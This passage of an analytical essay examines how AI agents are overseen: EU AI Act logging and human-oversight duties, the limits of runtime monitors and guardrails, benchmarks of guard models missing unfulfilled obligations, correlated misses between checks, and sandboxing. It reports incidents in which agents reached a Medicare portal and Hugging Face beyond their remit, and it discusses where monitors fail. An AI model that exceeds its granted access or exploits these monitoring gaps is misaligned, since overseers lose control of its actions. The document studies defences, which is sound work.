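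| Subject | What the Act requires for high-risk systems |
|---|---|
| Logging | The provider must build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people to identify risks and monitor the system in use. |
| Retention | The provider and the deployer must each keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose. The minimum is six months, unless other law, especially on data protection, provides otherwise. |
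| Access | The provider must give a competent authority access to the logs it controls if the authority makes a reasoned request. |
| Human oversight | The provider must design the system so that people can understand its limits, monitor it, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The deployer must assign this work to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. |

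As written, the Act's duties on human oversight cover all four of Passi and Singh's components. The Act also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. But an authority will find it much harder to check whether a company has given its reviewers enough time and information than whether it has kept its logs for six months.

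The Act's logging duty is far weaker than radical observability. It covers events relevant to certain purposes rather than every action, and it does not require anyone to read all the logs. Keeping logs for six months would have been enough to preserve the evidence in the Medicare case.

Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July and postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

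The Act also largely exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a system on the market or into service, but not tests in real-world conditions. OpenAI's agents were in training or evaluation when they got into the Medicare portal and Hugging Face. Even if both incidents had happened in Europe after 2027, the logging duties probably would not have applied.

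## Limits shared by guardrails and records

Suppose the team adds a rule that an agent must message a remote branch's last author after deleting the branch. A guardrail can block the deletion, but if it allows the command, it can't make the agent send the message afterward. A record can show that the agent sent no message, but only after the task has ended, because until then the agent might still send it. A more accurate guardrail or a more complete log would have the same limits.

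### Rules a monitor can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider showed that a monitor that can only watch a program's steps and halt the program can enforce only safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. Every violation of a safety property occurs at a definite step, and nothing the program does later can repair it.

One of his examples forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read" and "file read". It changes state when the program reads a file, and after that it halts the program if it tries to send a message. The rule that an agent must never delete a remote branch without approval is also a safety property.

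An obligation requires something to happen eventually. For example, a seller must deliver a service after a customer has paid. The seller could still deliver at any later time, so the monitor never reaches a step at which the seller has definitely broken the rule. Halting the seller would only ensure that the customer gets nothing. The monitor can enforce a weaker rule, that a paid seller does nothing else before delivering, but the seller can comply by doing nothing at all.

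A monitor can enforce a deadline counted in the program's own steps by halting the program before the last step. Time keeps passing after a halt, so the monitor can't enforce a deadline counted in seconds. A guardrail could therefore refuse every other action until the agent has told the branch's author, but it could not guarantee that the agent sends the message within an hour.

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker showed in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005) that monitors can enforce some obligations if they can also hold back or insert actions. Such a monitor holds the program's actions while letting it continue as if they had taken effect, then releases them once the whole sequence satisfies the policy. For the team's rule, the harness could hold the deletion until the agent had written the message, then release both. If the agent stopped before writing the message,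 the branch would not be deleted. The harness could also send the message itself.

Many guardrails can't hold actions in this way. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, considers a guardrail that must decide on each tool call before it runs, and a rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. If the guardrail allows the payment, the confirmation may never come. If it blocks the payment, it also stops agents that would have confirmed. Letting the guardrail replace one action with another makes no additional policies enforceable.

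Monitors that hold back or insert actions have limits too. A monitor can't insert an action that requires a secret key it doesn't have. Ligatti and colleagues also show that such a monitor can't enforce the rule that a program must eventually close everything it opens, if the program can have several things open at once. Suppose an agent keeps creating temporary passwords and always creates the next one before it cancels the previous one. It may eventually cancel each password, but at least one is always active, so the monitor can never safely release the actions it is holding.

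### Unfulfilled obligations

Most agent tasks end, so the harness can hold the agent's final message and check whether anything is still missing. "Never report the task as finished before telling the author" is a safety property, so a guardrail can enforce it if it detects the omission.

*Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether guard models detect obligations, which it defines as safety-critical actions that a task requires and the agent has not performed. In one case, an agent added a "Remember me" option to a web application's login and stopped when its tests passed. It had not made the server reject expired sessions, so an old login cookie still worked.

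Among coding runs that produced working code, 57% of GLM-5.3's runs had a safety failure involving an unfulfilled obligation, and 30% had one involving a forbidden action. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the figures were 46% and 34%. GPT-5.6 Sol assigned these labels, and the distinction depends partly on wording, since leaving out an expiry check could also count as the forbidden action of writing insecure code. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that omissions are the larger problem, but omissions are clearly common.

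To build their benchmark, Feng and colleagues ran agents based on four models on 1,000 software tasks, which gave 5,684 usable trajectories. GPT-5.6 Sol picked out promising ones and listed the obligations left at the end, and two experienced engineers corrected the lists. The final set has 240 trajectories. Half contain 339 unfulfilled obligations between them, and the other half come from the same tasks but contain none. Each guard received the task and the whole trajectory and had to list what was missing. The table gives 7 of the 14 existing models, and the guard that the team trained:

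| Guard | Obligations found | Lists with no omission or error | Clean runs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.0% | 9.2% | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47.8% | 9.2% | 20.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 32.2% | 10.0% | 4.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.3% | 0.8% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3Guard | 5.6% | 0.8% | 16.7% |
| AgentDoG 1.5 | 1.8% | 0% | 17.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ObligationGuard, trained for this job | 57.5% | 21.7% | 10.8% |

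Every existing model found fewer than half of the obligations. The three existing guards did worse than most of the general models, probably in part because their developers had trained them to detect forbidden actions, and perhaps also because the test asked for a list instead of a verdict. Five general models found an average of 43% of the obligations when the agent took at most four actions after the earliest obligation arose, but only 25% when it took more than sixteen. Their average also fell from 58% when there was one obligation to 24% when there were five.

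ObligationGuard is a Qwen3-8B model trained on 40,000 synthetic trajectories. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote that training data, drafted the benchmark's labels and judged whether each guard's answers matched them, so ObligationGuard may partly have learned GPT-5.6 Sol's idea of an obligation. Before discussing their differences, the engineers agreed on the complete list of obligations for only 82% of the trajectories, so some answers counted as errors are probably matters of opinion.

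A live test avoids most of these problems, because ordinary software tests decided the outcome. When a coding agent first tried to stop, the harness gave it the guard's list and let it continue. Without advice, 12 of 186 solutions both worked and passed the safety tests. That number rose to 15 with a plain reminder to recheck safety, 23 with Claude Opus 4.8's list, and 28 with ObligationGuard's list. The number of working solutions barely changed, from 51 to 50. Checking for omissions at the end therefore helps, but 22 of the 50 working solutions produced with ObligationGuard's list still failed the safety tests. The guards also received no written policy, so they could not have known about a local rule such as telling a branch's author.

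### Two checks that miss the same cases

A company might expect a guardrail and a later reviewer to make up for each other's mistakes. Let a be the guardrail's miss rate, b the reviewer's miss rate and ρ the correlation between their misses. Then:

Share of unacceptable actions that both miss = a·b + ρ · √(a(1 − a) · b(1 − b))

Anthropic published a 17% miss rate for auto mode. If the reviewer misses 20%, and auto mode and the reviewer miss independently, both miss 0.17 × 0.20 = 3.4%. If their misses instead have a correlation of 0.5, both miss 3.4% + 0.5 × 15.0%, or about 11%.

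Out of 1,000 unacceptable actions, the guardrail lets 170 through. A reviewer whose misses are independent of the guardrail's would find 136 of them, but one whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the guardrail's would find only about 61. In either case, all 170 actions have already taken effect, so the reviewer reduces the number of undiscovered mistakes but not the total.

Nobody seems to have measured this correlation for a deployed guardrail and its reviewer. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured it for nine language models on a classification task and found an average of 0.39 between pairs, ranging from 0.16 to 0.60. With those values, the share that both miss in the example would be 9.3%, with a range from 5.8% to 12.5%. This is only a rough guide, since the task was different and the correlation covered all errors, not just misses.

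Correlation also limits what a company gains from adding more judges. For k judges with an average correlation of ρ, the number of independent judges that would provide the same evidence is:

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

For the nine models, this is 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, or about 51. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

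Choosing models from different companies makes them somewhat less likely to share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of several hundred models on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On a larger leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%, and a shared developer raised the agreement by 6.6 percentage points and a shared architecture by 7.6.

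But accurate models tended to make the same mistakes even when they came from different companies. On the first leaderboard, sharing a developer raised agreement by only 2.2 points, while two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often. Companies want accurate models for both jobs, so they will probably choose a pair with similar errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) likewise found that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate shared errors. In one of its datasets, errors depended noticeably on family, yet ten judges were still equivalent to only 3.36 independent ones. These results come from answering questions and comparing texts, so they may not apply exactly to judging agents' actions.

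A guard can also make the same errors as the agent it checks. Kim and colleagues had one model mark other models' answers and found that it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. It did so because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that judges favoured models from their own family in all four families it tested. When a Claude model checks a Claude agent, as in auto mode, both may therefore misread "old branches" in the same way.

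Giving a reviewer different evidence can help more than using a different model. Ray shows that, for a single decision, no combination of judges can do better than the best possible rule based on the same information. If neither the guardrail nor the reviewer has evidence of the colleague's tests, both will tend to accept the deletion of payments-retry, even if they come from different companies. A reviewer that also has the server's download log could catch the mistake.

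### Harm spread over steps and agents

Some harm comes from a series of actions that are each allowed. Marc Brooker's *Agent Safety is a Box* gives a sample rule that lets an agent issue refunds below $500. An agent that misunderstands a request could issue a thousand mistaken refunds of $499, losing $499,000 in total, and the rule would allow each one. A rule can prevent this if the monitor remembers earlier actions, for example by adding up the refunds issued each day.

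Such memory works when somebody knows what to count. According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), current runtime monitors guarantee safety for only one or a few steps. Methods that examine every possible sequence of steps can check richer rules, but the number of possible situations becomes unmanageable in realistic tasks.

Rules that cover many steps are also hard to write correctly. The policy in *Tether* (2026), a system that keeps track of earlier actions, has 24 rules as well as lists of exceptions. To find mistakes, the developers have a language model either write a proof that the policy never permits a given bad outcome or propose a sequence of actions that leads to one. Software can check the proof, but someone still has to specify the bad outcome.

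A learned guardrail's misses add up over a task, as its false alarms do. If a task contains five unacceptable actions and the guardrail has an independent 17% chance of missing each one, the chance that at least one gets through is 61%. In practice, a refusal also changes what the agent does next. Ray gives an example of two systems that behave identically without a guardrail, but after a refusal, one stops safely and the other proposes a new violation. A team cannot tell from tests on stored trajectories which system it has.

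A monitor that remembers everything one agent did can still miss harm caused by the combined actions of several agents. Suppose the policy lets an agent delete a remote branch if a backup exists, and delete a backup if the branch is still on the server. At 14:04, the clean-up agent confirms that payments-retry has a backup, while a second agent, which is freeing storage space, confirms that the branch still exists. At 14:05, the clean-up agent deletes the branch and the second agent deletes the backup. Both agents followed the policy based on the information they had, so neither trajectory contains a violation.

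A single check for both agents could prevent this by handling one deletion at a time and rechecking the condition just before each. Otherwise, a reviewer would have to combine the two records, as the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in did to learn how hundreds of agents had worked together.

### Harm that cannot be undone

A record helps repair harm only if somebody reads it in time. Suppose the team's server keeps the contents of deleted branches for 30 days. The team can restore payments-retry if the colleague's tests fail the next morning. But if nobody looks for the branch for two months, even a perfect log will only show how the work was lost. OpenAI took 54 days to document its agent's access to the Medicare portal, which would have been too late to restore the branch.

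Some actions leave no time to correct them. A bank might reverse a mistaken payment, and a team can replace a leaked password, but nobody can make a recipient forget a customer's medical details. Holding the action back isn't always possible either. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor can't withhold an email until it observes what the program does with the reply, because the email must be sent before there can be a reply, and the sending can't then be undone.

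A guardrail's misses matter most for these actions, because its verdict is the last chance to prevent the harm and a later review helps least. Guardrails, records and isolation would probably all be less reliable against an agent that deliberately tried to evade oversight, and tests on unintentional mistakes do not measure how much less.

### Isolation, narrow permissions and reversible changes

Some writers conclude that organisations shouldn't rely on close monitoring. The essay *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, from Understanding AI, argues that organisations already know how to delegate work to people they don't fully trust. They give each person only the access the job requires and review important proposals before carrying them out.

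The essay's author found Claude Code's approval requests hard to understand and soon gave it blanket permission for many commands. He sees more promise in running each agent in its own sandbox, a closed environment with only the files and tools for one task and usually no real user data, so that nobody has to watch the agent's steps. If the result is bad, the user deletes the sandbox and starts again. If it is good, the code goes through the usual tests, a developer's review and a gradual release, and version control lets the team reverse a harmful change.

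Agents are easier to confine than employees in one respect, because a company can create a separate copy for each task with separate permissions. Deleting an agent's sandbox also fulfills some obligations automatically, such as removing a decrypted file the agent left there, but it doesn't fulfill others, such as adding a missing expiry check to the login code.

Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, wants agents to act on the outside world only through an external gateway that enforces fixed, exact rules on every tool call. If the rules say that a refund can't exceed the purchase price and that each order gets only one, the company knows the most it can lose, whatever the agent does. His employer sells such a gateway, but the argument doesn't depend on the product. Fixed rules need not make an agent less useful. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that they can raise task success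 by blocking a mistaken change that the agent could not have recovered from, which agrees with the earlier results on symbolic guardrails.

The main objection to sandboxing is that useful agents need access to real systems. Brooker himself notes that agents usually achieve their goals through side effects, such as changing files, calling services and making payments. A sandbox postpones those effects, but somebody eventually has to let them happen. The essay accepts that using an agent's code in the real world creates additional risks, and proposes human review to address them. Review works well for a factory blueprint, which people can study for weeks before construction, but less well for an agent that answers hundreds of customers a day, because people who approve that many messages will soon stop reading them.

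The branch example is a fair test of both positions, because the programmer wants a change on a server that other people use:

| Safeguard | What happens to payments-retry | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The agent works on a copy and cannot reach the server | It survives | The old branches on the server remain |
| The agent can delete only branches that the programmer created | It survives if the colleague created it | Dead branches created by other people remain |
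| The programmer approves a list of deletions | It probably disappears, because the programmer doesn't know about the tests | A few minutes of the programmer's time |
| The last author of each branch approves its deletion | It survives if the colleague answers correctly | The clean-up waits for replies |
| The server moves deleted branches to an archive for 30 days | It disappears, the tests fail that night, and the colleague restores it | One night's tests and some storage |

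The case for isolation and reversibility is strong here. The archive lets the agent finish the whole job, and no model has to guess whether anybody needs a branch. The archive would protect payments-retry better than auto mode's classifier, which let through most of the unauthorised branch deletions in the independent test. The team would still want a record of which agent removed the branch, but nobody would need to read every trajectory.

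The archive works because the failed tests reveal the mistake quickly and restoring the branch repairs nearly all the damage. If the agent sends the branch's code to the wrong customer, tests won't reveal the mistake and restoring the branch won't repair the damage. A narrow permission could limit the agent to approved addresses, but the wrong customer may be on that list. For actions like this, a team has to withhold the access, ask a person each time, or rely on a guardrail that will sometimes be wrong.
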